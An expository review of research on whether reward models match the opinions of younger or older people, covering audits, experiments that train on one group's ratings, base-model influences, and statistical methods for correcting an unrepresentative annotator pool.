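The ranking may partly reflect how spread out each group's answers are. If a reward model hardly distinguishes between four answers, its shares will all be close to 25%. A group that answers 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% would then have an alignment of about 0.97 with it, while a group that answers 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% would have 0.70. The model would match the first group better even though it barely favors any answer. People with strong political views probably cluster at one end of many scales, which would explain why they ranked low. Auditors could test this by calculating every group's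 alignment with a model that scores all answers equally. If the age groups ranked in the same order, the correlation of 0.8 would be weak evidence about which opinions reward models favor.

Differences in the scale of models' scores also complicate comparisons between them. Doubling all of a model's scores doesn't change which answer it prefers, but it gives that answer a larger share. On PRISM, alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, and differences in scale could explain some of that gap.

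### Telling the reward model the person's age

A single reward model could serve several age groups if it adjusted its scores to the person. Elle tested this by adding a description of the person to the survey questions in three ways. For age, the prompt stated "My current age is" followed by an age group, told the model to answer as if it were in that group, or included a question about age and its answer.

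None of these reliably moved the scores towards the opinions of the group described. Most models matched people better without the description. The effects on alignment were statistically significant but small (0.06 to 0.15, depending on the method).

This is discouraging for developers who hope that a reward model will adapt on its own, but survey questions are an unusual task for a reward model, which learns to judge the quality of an assistant's responses rather than to predict what a 67-year-old thinks about robots. A more direct test would compare its scores for cautious and bold savings advice when the user is 25 and when the user is 67.

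### Comparing the two audits

Elle found that models ranked groups consistently, while Li and colleagues found that the age disparity varied fivefold between models. Both findings can hold, because all the models could agree most with the same age group and differ only in the size of the gap between that group and the others.

The results for education are harder to reconcile. Less educated people were among the best matched in the Pew data, but education made a significant difference to agreement in only two of the nine models tested on PRISM. The two audits have no reward model in common and measure different things. A model could reproduce someone's views on immigration and still fail to predict which of two recipes that person would prefer. The low correlation within education groups (0.42) also suggests that their order was not very consistent across reward models.

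The order was also less stable when Elle repeated the analysis with PRISM's ratings, and the correlations between models ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the attribute. PRISM's self-chosen topics and small groups could both obscure a real pattern, or the pattern in the Pew data could depend on the questions Pew asked.

### Averages that cancel out

A reward model can perform well in general and still be socially biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 reward models and related systems, and examined five in depth. In one test, a model scored two continuations of the same text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Leading reward models preferred the continuation that contradicted the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. The average across these four categories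 was close to zero, which made the models look neutral.

Among the 24 models with published results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes (correlation 0.56) and religious stereotypes (0.52) more, but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). A developer who chose the model with the best score could therefore get less racial and religious bias but more gender bias.

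Their bias tests have no category for age, but the same cancellation could affect an audit by age. A reward model might favour younger people's choices on investments and older people's choices on whether to break a rule, yet have equal overall agreement rates with the two groups. PRISM combines all topics in one rate, and Elle's alignment averages over all the questions, so neither figure would show this. Separate agreement rates for financial and moral questions would be more useful for testing the predictions about age.

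Different tests for the same bias can also give conflicting results. Among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in depth, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. One of their tests measured whether reward models scored the more pleasant of two situations higher. Accuracy on the standard version was 42% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%. On a test of everyday moral judgement, clearer instructions raised one model's accuracy from 39% to over 99%. The models could apparently make these judgements, but the original prompts had not clearly asked for them.

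This matters for Elle's audit, which used one format for all the survey questions. A check of many formats found no significant change in how the models ranked the answers, but it covered only one question. Similar checks on more questions, including some where young and old people disagree, would make the age results more convincing.

### Earlier findings about language models' own opinions

Researchers compared language models with age groups before they examined reward models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed the method that Elle later extended, and compared language models' answers with those of American survey respondents. The models poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 and over, among other groups. In the same year, *NLPositionality*, by Santy, Liang and colleagues, reported that the datasets and models it tested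 were closer to younger people in their judgements of social acceptability and hate speech.

Those findings are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models several times. The findings also concern complete language models, whose answers depend on pretraining and instruction tuning as well as on any reward model. A poor match with older people is therefore weak evidence that young annotators caused it, especially since older people may also have written less of the online text the models learned from.

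### Which models the audits cover and what could explain the results

The audits cover open models, which anyone can download and run. All seven models that Elle tested date from 2023. The nine that Li and colleagues tested include newer ones, built on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Neither audit includes the leading companies' current reward models.

Differences within some pairs of models suggest that Anthropic's 2022 labels, which came from a mostly young group of crowdworkers, may contribute to the age gaps. FsfairX and ArmoRM are built on the same version of Llama 3. The data for FsfairX included Anthropic's labels, while the listed data for ArmoRM did not. FsfairX had an age disparity of 4.4 points, and ArmoRM had one of 2.0. In a pair built on the same version of Mistral 7B, the model trained partly on Anthropic's labels had a disparity of 5.1 points, and the other had one of 3.1.

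One would expect this pattern if young annotators had tilted the scores, but it is weak evidence. The datasets in each pair differed in many other ways, and a disparity does not show which age group the model favoured. Two other models were trained on a different collection whose listed sources do not include Anthropic's labels, and their disparities were 4.6 and 5.0 points.

The Pew results fit the explanation less well. Three of Elle's models came from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers had a median age of 26, and another, Starling, learned from a language model's judgements. If annotators' ages determined which groups a reward model matched, models trained on such different labels should have produced different orders of groups. The similar orders suggest the influence of something the models share, such as overlapping training data, similar pretraining text or the effect of evenly spread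 scores. The base model is a plausible influence, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that ten leading open reward models had inherited differences in values from their base models.

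## Experiments that change the raters or the base model

The models in an audit differ in their annotators, base models and training methods at the same time, but an experiment can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. When researchers trained models on the labels of one demographic group at a time, the group's politics, ethnicity and gender slightly affected the models' behaviour. The closest experiment on age gave no clear sign that a model learns the preferences of the age group that labelled its data. Changing the base model also made a difference, even with identical labels.

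### Ratings of the same replies

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Some prompts were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A small language model without safety training wrote the replies, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

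Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The researchers drew the replies at random from a pool of about 1,760, so differences between groups could not come from their choice of topics, as they could in PRISM. They removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast, according to the extended version of the paper (2025).

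Ali and colleagues report differences between groups as percentages, such as men rating replies 18% less toxic than women did. Their statistical method uses odds, so these percentages are best read as changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. The table's last column shows what each change would mean if half of the comparison group agreed that a reply had the quality being rated.

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds | Share agreeing, instead of 50% |
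|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +27.9% | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

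The only age effect is fairly large, equivalent to about d = 0.3, but it appears in a single age band. No other band differed significantly from the youngest, so this is weak evidence of a steady trend. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that older adults were underrepresented. Age had no consistent effect on toxicity ratings, which adds to the doubt about whether older or younger raters are stricter about safety.

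People in their fifties could also rate every reply as less helpful than younger people do and still prefer the same replies. The two groups' preference labels would then match.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues next tested whether such differences carry over into a trained model. They took equal numbers of ratings from two groups, such as women and men, and used DPO to train one copy of a language model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' replies.

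| Ratings used in training | Compared with | Difference in the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | 5.0 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants' | Black participants' | 4.7 points more emotionally aware |
| Women's | Men's | 3.4 points less toxic |

These figures are percentage points, and they differ from the paper's detailed results by about 0.1. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings made replies about 24 points less toxic than no training, so the gap between women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that effect. Training on emotional awareness raised the score by only about eight points, so the gaps by politics and ethnicity are relatively large.

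Technical choices often mattered more than who the raters were. When the researchers trained for both qualities together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and another training algorithm by 2.0. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 8.4 points.

Models trained on ratings from the stricter groups scored higher. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware, but models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. This may be because a group that approves of most replies gives the model less information about which ones to avoid.

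Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to that of White liberals. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't show that it would agree equally with every group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' unprompted ratings of text were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. If GPT-4o-mini leans the same way, it would give a model lower scores for having learned Black participants' preferences well. Having new raters from each group judge both models would settle this.

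The differences were consistent across the seven language models, but all seven were trained on the same people's ratings. Training more models does not reduce the chance that these liberals or women were unusual. A better check would be to divide the participants into two random groups, train a model on each group's ratings and measure how much the two models differ. If random groups often produced a gap of three or four points, the gap between women and men would be weak evidence of a gender difference.

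Ethnicity may also be confounded with country. The German participants rated replies translated into German, so if nearly all the Black participants lived in the United States, the Black and White groups would also differ in country and language.

Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on younger and older participants' ratings because their training experiments covered only toxicity and emotional awareness, and they had found no consistent age effect on ratings of either. They also used DPO, which does not produce a separate reward model. Their results support the idea that changing the raters can change the model, and give a rough size for the change, but the effect of rater age could be smaller or zero.

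### Younger and older people's views of fairness

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 Americans whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment but leave up a nearly identical one about a different group. Each person saw 20 such pairs. In one pair, the writer asked how many Muslims lived in a town in the first comment and how many Lutherans in the second. The researchers deliberately chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

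Participants could answer that deleting only one of the comments would be unfair, or choose one of three answers that accepted unequal treatment. They answered once for themselves and once as they thought the average American would.

People aged 38 and over were less likely than younger people to accept unequal treatment of the comments, but more likely to guess that the average American would accept it. According to the table of results, their odds of accepting it were 0.85 times those of younger people. If half of the younger group accepted it for some pair of comments, about 46% of the older group would. The older group's odds of guessing that the average American would accept it were 1.27 times those of the younger group, so if half of the younger group guessed this, about 56% of the older group would.

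The paper's text states the opposite on both points, describing younger annotators as more likely to favour similar treatment and less likely to expect it of the average American. The wording about age is probably the mistake, because the text on race, politics and education agrees with the table, and the sentence just before the one about younger annotators repeats the figures of 0.85 and 1.27 for the older group. Confirming this would require checking the public data.

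The evidence for either direction is also weaker than the published significance level (P < .001) suggests. The analysis, like Pei and Jurgens's study of offensiveness, had no baseline for each annotator, and some people's answers were far from independent of one another. About 8.5% of participants wanted equal treatment for every pair they saw, often because they opposed all moderation.

### Classifiers trained on one age group

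Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the annotators' answers, using BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than today's reward models. The 1,500 disputed pairs alone were too hard to learn from, so they added an earlier, larger dataset. Most of that dataset recorded only guesses about the average American, so the classifiers learned those guesses instead of people's own views.

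The table gives each classifier's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy on each of the two answers, averaged. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on labels from | Tested on labels from under-38s | Tested on labels from people aged 38 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Under-38s | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| People aged 38 and over | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 60.0% | 66.0% |

The classifier trained on younger people's labels predicted both age groups' labels better than the one trained on older people's labels. If a model simply took on its raters' preferences, the classifier trained on older people's labels should have been better for the older group. All three classifiers also did better on the older group's labels, including the one trained without any of them.

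Averaged over the table, accuracy was 59.8% when the training and test labels came from the same age group and 59.0% when they came from different groups. This difference of less than one percentage point is well within the margin of error of nearly two points. By the same calculation, accuracy was 2.8 points higher when the groups matched by race (White or non-White) and 0.8 points lower when they matched by gender.

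The test could not detect whether classifiers inherited any general tendency of older people to choose unequal treatment more often. Before testing a classifier on a group, Lerner and colleagues adjusted how readily it predicted unequal treatment to make it as accurate as possible for that group, which removed any such tendency. Training and testing on the same age group could therefore improve accuracy only if older and younger people disagreed about which pairs deserved unequal treatment. A general tendency to give higher or lower scores would likewise not affect a reward model's preferences, because only the differences between its scores matter.

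Lerner and colleagues did find a difference by age when they retrained the classifiers on 20 random splits of the data. Classifiers trained on younger people's labels differed significantly in accuracy from those trained on older people's labels when tested on data from all annotators. But this shows only that one group's labels produced better classifiers, which could be because of the number of labels, their consistency or the pairs they covered.

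The younger group's labels were much less consistent. On a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 to 0.5, people under 38 averaged 0.36 and older people averaged 0.12. This could explain why the older group was easier to predict. But disagreement does not explain the pattern for race or gender, because White people and women were easier to predict than others even though they disagreed slightly more.

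A problem in the data could also explain the result. In one description of the combined dataset, 54% of the annotators are under 38, but in a breakdown by gender, race, age and politics, only 17% are (438 of 2,598). About 449 participants in the new survey were under 38, so the breakdown would make sense if the researchers had counted nearly everyone from the earlier dataset as 38 or over. The earlier dataset contained most of the easy pairs, so if the classifiers used the same grouping, they would have predicted the "older" labels better because the pairs were easier, whatever the annotators' ages.

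Even if the grouping was correct, these classifiers provide little evidence about a reward model that learns from people's own preferences between two answers. They do show that when two groups label differently, a model trained on one group's labels won't necessarily work best for that group. The model may learn what the groups have in common, and how well it does so depends on the quality and difficulty of the labels.

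### The same labels and different base models

Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the base model. They needed a way to compare what two reward models value, and used one-word answers:

1. They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. The reward model scored a large set of possible one-word answers, in some tests every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.
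3. They ranked the answers by score.
4. They compared the ranks of words from lists that psychologists had compiled for different values.

They mainly compared agency words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), with communion words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). They first tested ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, with 54 versions of the question. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower, with effects of d = 0.40 to 0.43. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best, so the reward models were not favouring certain words regardless of the question.

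The ten answers that Gemma reward models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama reward models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Those ten models came from several developers, so their training data could have contributed to the difference between Llama and Gemma. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference labels and settings and the standard Bradley–Terry formula. The difference appeared again, and since the labels were identical, the annotators could not have caused it.

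### Where the values came from

The base models already had the same leanings before any reward training. When asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama gave higher probabilities to agency words than Gemma did, and Gemma gave higher probabilities to communion words. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed this difference.

To find the largest differences between two base models, Christian and colleagues adapted the log ratio of probabilities that DPO uses as a score. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

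½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first part gives little weight to words that neither model would use. If Llama answers "Freedom" with probability 0.6 and Gemma with probability 0.1, the score is 0.35 × log 6, or about 0.63. A meaningless word fragment might be a thousand times more likely under Llama, but its score is practically zero if both probabilities are below one in a billion.

When the researchers compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 entries and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to small models.

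### How many labels it takes to reduce the difference

Training on about 77,000 labels pulled the two reward models closer together. The Gemma model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model did the opposite, raising "families" and lowering "decision". The rankings mostly settled after about a third of the training, and further training on the same labels did not close the remaining gap.

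Christian and colleagues then varied the number of labels from about 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank with more labels, and they estimate that it took roughly 100,000 or more to largely remove it. The source of the labels made little difference.

That number depends on the models and the method. When a further test used Alibaba's Qwen as the base model, a clear gap remained between it and the other two even after more than 100,000 labels. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 labels, but that group used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

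Commercial developers can collect labels on this scale, as Meta did for Llama 2. A small open reward model, or one trained on a few thousand labels from a hard-to-recruit group such as people over 65, would probably keep more of its base model's leanings.

Two reward models can favour different answers even when the same people labelled their data, so a reward model that matches young people's opinions in an audit may not have had young annotators. The base model affects the assistant both through the reward model and as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

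The experiment does not show how large this influence is on questions where young and old people disagree. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are very different from advice on savings. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" could be associated with bolder advice, but the word rankings don't show whether it is. The age of the people who wrote the pretraining text might also affect a base model's values, but Christian and colleagues did not examine this.

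### Training a model to be harmless can make it cautious with money

The purpose of the labels can also change a model's attitude to risk, whoever supplies them. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five tests of risk preference, similar to those economists use with people, and repeated each test 100 times per model. In one test, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much.

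Models that ranked as safer in an outside assessment tended to take less risk. The relationship was weak, explaining 8% to 9% of the variation in two of the tests. It could also have other causes, since larger or newer models might be both safer and more cautious.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng therefore fine-tuned five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb. They then repeated the risk tests. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, which had the least safety training beforehand.

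| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Share of savings in stocks instead of bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Few of the training examples were about money. Some of the harmlessness examples contained the word "risk", but training on the helpfulness or honesty examples alone also made Mistral more cautious. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking.

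The fully trained Mistral stayed cautious even when the researchers told it to be risk-loving, and still bet nothing in the gamble. The version trained only on harmlessness followed the same instruction and bet $9 out of $10, slightly more than the original model.

Mistral's results may overstate the effect. Its accuracy on a sentiment recognition test fell from 70% to 17% after the training, while the other four models' accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the training altered more than Mistral's ethics, and a model that had become generally more negative might also avoid gambles.

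None of this tests how annotators' ages affect a model. Every model learned from the same examples, which had fixed correct answers, so the people who labeled them never varied. The models were also trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, rather than on a reward model's scores.

The result offers another explanation for an assistant's caution about money, which makes that caution poor evidence of who trained it. Even if young annotators prefer slightly bolder investment advice, labels that reward refusing dangerous requests could push the same model towards caution. For Mistral, the share of savings in stocks fell from about 58% to 35%, while Dohmen and colleagues calculated a drop of less than one percentage point for a population ten years older. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that what annotators are asked to reward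 could easily matter more than their age.

### What a direct test of age would require

None of these experiments trained separate reward models on the preference labels of younger and older people. Such a test could combine their methods:

1. Younger and older annotators judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Some pairs differ mainly in how cautious the advice is.
2. The researchers train one reward model on each group's labels, using equal numbers of labels and the same base model, then repeat the process with another base model.
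3. They also train reward models on random groups of mixed ages, to see how much the scores change when only the individuals change.
4. On new questions, they compare the gap between the scores of the cautious and bold answers across all the reward models.

PRISM could support a rough version of this experiment. Its participants aged 55 and over supplied roughly 13,000 pairs, about as many as the smallest training set that Christian and colleagues used. With that little data, the base model would still strongly influence the result, so researchers would have to compare younger and older groups using the same base model. The result would also be harder to interpret because PRISM participants chose their own topics.

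The expected effect is small. Based on the impulsiveness results of Taubenfeld and colleagues, the score gaps of reward models that perfectly learned each age group's preferences would differ by about 0.08. On the question about lying on a form for a sick parent, the predicted difference is about 0.36. Age would be a convincing explanation only if reward models trained on random groups of annotators differed from one another by clearly less than the predicted difference.

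## Ways to correct for an unrepresentative pool

A developer whose annotators are much younger than its users can recruit older annotators, give older annotators' labels more weight, or change how the reward model learns from disagreement. Every correction costs money or reduces precision or accuracy, so its value depends on how much the age groups disagree. Most corrections also don't change the values a reward model gets from its base model.

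### Recruiting by age

To set age quotas, a developer chooses a target population, such as its users or the adult public, and divides it into age bands. It stops recruiting for each band once it is full. It also has to limit how many labels each person gives. A few workers produced most of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, so a pool with balanced ages could still have produced unbalanced labels.

Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance of ages in their study of replies about gender, but 44% of participants were aged 18 to 30 and only 4% (46 of 1,095) were over 60, according to the extended version of their paper (2025). Participants received about $6,000 in total, or roughly $5.50 each. Equal numbers in all five age bands would have required another 173 people over 60, which would have cost less than $1,000 at that rate. The main obstacle was therefore probably the supply of older people on Prolific,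 although higher pay might have attracted more of them. HUMAINE, run by Prolific's own staff, did collect thousands of comparisons from people aged 55 and over.

A quota sets how many older people take part but not which ones. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably more at ease with technology than most people of that age. If that also makes her preferences more like those of younger people, the quota will look successful without adding the views it was meant to add. Recruiting by post or telephone and helping people use the software would reach other older people, but each label would cost much more.

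Quality checks can also unbalance a pool recruited by quota if one age group fails tests of attention or speed more often than others. Developers should therefore count only the people who pass toward each quota.

Balancing age alone may not be enough either, because the effect of age can depend on politics, as Maurer and colleagues found for hate speech. But quotas for combinations of traits soon become impractical. Three age bands, three political groups, two genders and four ethnic groups make 72 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 would have only about 14 people for each.

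### Giving some labels more weight

Reweighting corrects labels that a developer already has. Each label gets the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the labels

Suppose younger annotators supplied 800 of 1,000 labels and the target population is half younger and half older. A younger annotator's label gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and an older annotator's gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group's weights now add up to 500. Training multiplies each label's term in the log-likelihood by its weight:

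ℓ = Σ weight × log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

In the 80/20 example, this lowers the bold answer's share from 56% to 50% and closes the gap between the two scores.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 labels. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

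1. The weights add up to 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5 = 1,000.
2. Their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5.
3. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640.

The 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones, and the standard error of the bold answer's share rises from about 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. This increase is small compared with the six-point bias that the weighting removes.

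When the groups barely differ, reweighting can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. An 80/20 pool would shift Taubenfeld and colleagues' impulsiveness result by only 0.6 points. On similar questions, reweighting would lower the expected squared error, which counts both bias and noise, only with more than about 3,900 labels. With the 20-point difference in the invented example, about 40 labels would be enough.

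Reweighting reduces the effective sample much more when the imbalance is greater. If older annotators supplied only 5% of the labels, each of their labels would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample would fall to 190. If they supplied none, the formula would divide by zero, and reweighting could not recover their opinions.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent. If four people supplied all 200 labels from older annotators, reweighting would give those four people, and any unusual tastes they had, half of the influence. If all four were retired engineers, reweighting for age would also give engineers' views more weight. In a dataset like PRISM, where people choose their own topics, giving older people's labels more weight also gives more weight to the questions they asked.

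When each pair has only one label, a large enough reward model can eventually fit every label regardless of its weight, so the weights lose much of their effect. Stopping training early limits this, but developers should still check the model's scores on new questions instead of assuming that balanced weights have produced balanced scores.

### Keeping the disagreement

When several people judge the same response, the developer has to decide what to do with conflicting judgements. Ali and colleagues compared five options by turning a set of toxicity ratings into five training sets and using each to train the same seven language models. On average, 3.1 people had rated each of the 1,761 responses, and in about 85% of cases they gave different ratings on the five-point scale.

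| Method | What the models learned from | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | 24.2 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One rater | The first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Full consensus | Only replies on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Using all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (24.2/15.8 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among annotators contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

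Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, which complicates this conclusion, because an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Both methods use everyone's opinion, so they may have worked better mainly because they reduce the influence of any one odd rating.

The amount of data probably also mattered. Keeping every rating gives 5,475, while keeping one per reply gives 1,761. If all raters agreed on about 15% of replies, the consensus models were trained on only about 260 of them. Training on random samples of equal size would separate the effect of the method from that of having more data.

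Lower toxicity also does not mean better representation. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, so the experiment does not show whether people outvoted by the majority would have liked the less toxic replies better.

When a pool has too many young people, majority voting adds to the bias. Keeping every vote avoids that increase, but the original six-point bias remains because younger annotators still cast most of the votes.

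Finer rating scales may help preserve strong feelings, which a choice between two answers does not record. In another of Ali and colleagues' experiments, toxicity fell by 24.2 points with the five-point scale, 22.5 with the three-point scale and 19.8 with the two-point scale. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it again had less data.

A reward model can also represent disagreement by giving each answer a distribution of scores. An answer that everyone quite likes could have the same average score as one that half of people love and half hate, but a much narrower spread. A developer could then train the assistant to present both sides when the spread is wide.

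*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a weakness of this approach. Preference labels alone cannot determine the spread, because doubling every average score and every spread would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The paper adds rough quality ratings (good, normal or bad) from another reward model or a language model. These ratings are cheap, but they could introduce that model's biases. Even with them, a wide spread doesn't show which age group holds which view.

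### Modelling groups and individuals

A reward model trained with information about who gave each label can learn different scores for different people. Elle found that describing a person's age in the prompt did not reliably change existing reward models' scores in the right direction, so a developer would probably have to record annotators' ages and include them in training. The trained model could then score an answer once for each age group, and the developer could average those scores with any weights or use the score for the user's group.

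Using scores from the user's own age group risks stereotyping users by age. In the 80/20 example, 60% of older annotators prefer the cautious answer. An assistant trained on that group's scores with β = 0.1, starting from even odds, would give older users the cautious answer about 98% of the time, although 40% of them prefer the bold one. It would still match older users' choices about 60% of the time, compared with 42% for the assistant trained on pooled labels. Real age groups seem to differ much less than this, so the benefit would be smaller, but the assistant would still stereotype users by age.

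Modelling each annotator individually avoids stereotyping them by group. *PEBS* (2026) starts from a pooled reward model and adjusts its scores for each annotator using empirical-Bayes shrinkage. This statistical method generally gives a person's record more weight as it grows. Suppose Maria chose the cautious answer in 8 of 10 comparisons, and the average annotator chooses it half the time. Shrinkage might weight her record and the average equally, giving an estimate that she chooses the cautious answer 65% of the time. After 90 comparisons, her record might get 90% of the weight.

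The pooled model in *PEBS* was trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs rated by 1,113 people, and it correctly predicted 64.0% of pairs rated by 278 other people. A model with one-fourteenth as many parameters did only about three points worse, so size alone contributed little. The 36% that the pooled model got wrong could include real differences in taste, but also inconsistent ratings, which are common in PRISM and which no model of a person's preferences could predict.

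A new user has no recorded preferences, so a model of that user's preferences has to start from the annotator pool's average, including any bias caused by the annotators' ages. It could start from the average for the user's age group instead, but Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing new annotators' demographics hardly improved predictions of their ratings.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model learns to predict each annotator's judgement, and the developer then chooses which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. To judge savings advice, for instance, a developer could ask for a jury of 12 with four members over 60.

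Jury learning makes the choice of whose views to include explicit, whereas an ordinary reward model adopts the proportions of its annotator pool. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that accounting properly for minority groups' labels lowers a toxicity classifier's measured performance, which they took as a sign that no classifier can please everyone. The method also depends on the original annotators. If the pool contained only three people over 60, every juror over 60 would be modeled on one of those three.

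According to Coyne, the method of Ramesh and colleagues (2024) gives priority to groups with a higher cumulative loss, meaning those whose preferences the model has fit worst so far. In the 80/20 example, equalizing the two groups' losses gives the two answers equal scores, just as reweighting does. The method protects the older group no matter how few labels it supplied.

A group's loss can be high because its members disagree or label carelessly, even if the model hasn't neglected them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a group that splits evenly between two answers has an average loss of at least 0.69 per label, whatever scores the model gives the answers. A group that agrees 90% of the time can have a loss as low as 0.33. Training that gives more weight to high-loss groups could therefore keep adding weight to a divided or careless group without serving it any better.

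A developer may also be unsure how much weight to give each group. For choosing among finished models in this situation, Khalaf and colleagues find the mix of models that does best under the least favourable group weights. They divided votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing models, by the language of the prompt. Using the pooled votes selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while their method selected a mix of four models. They did not apply the method to training a reward model or to age groups.

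### Making the scores equal

Li and colleagues tried to correct finished reward models. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), has three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers controversial questions in the role of members of different demographic groups.
2. The researchers select pairs of these answers that the reward model scores very differently.
3. They train the reward model to give the two answers in each pair similar scores, without changing its parameters too much.

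The quantity to minimize is

(1 − λ) × average of (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and θ and θ₀ are the model's new and original parameters. A large λ keeps the model close to its original state. Li and colleagues point out that with λ = 0, the model could reach a perfect result by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless.

They tested FaRM on two reward models. The table averages disparity over all nine demographic attributes, and the other rows are scores out of 100 on tests of how well a reward model identifies the better answer.

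| Measure | Gemma 2B: before | Gemma 2B: after | Llama 3.2 3B: before | Llama 3.2 3B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement disparity | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The disparity fell by more than 40% in both models, to a little over three percentage points. The Llama model's error rate on ordinary chat more than doubled, from 8.4% to 18.2%, though Li and colleagues call the loss of ability slight. They tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new data. The averages do not show how much the gap between age groups changed.

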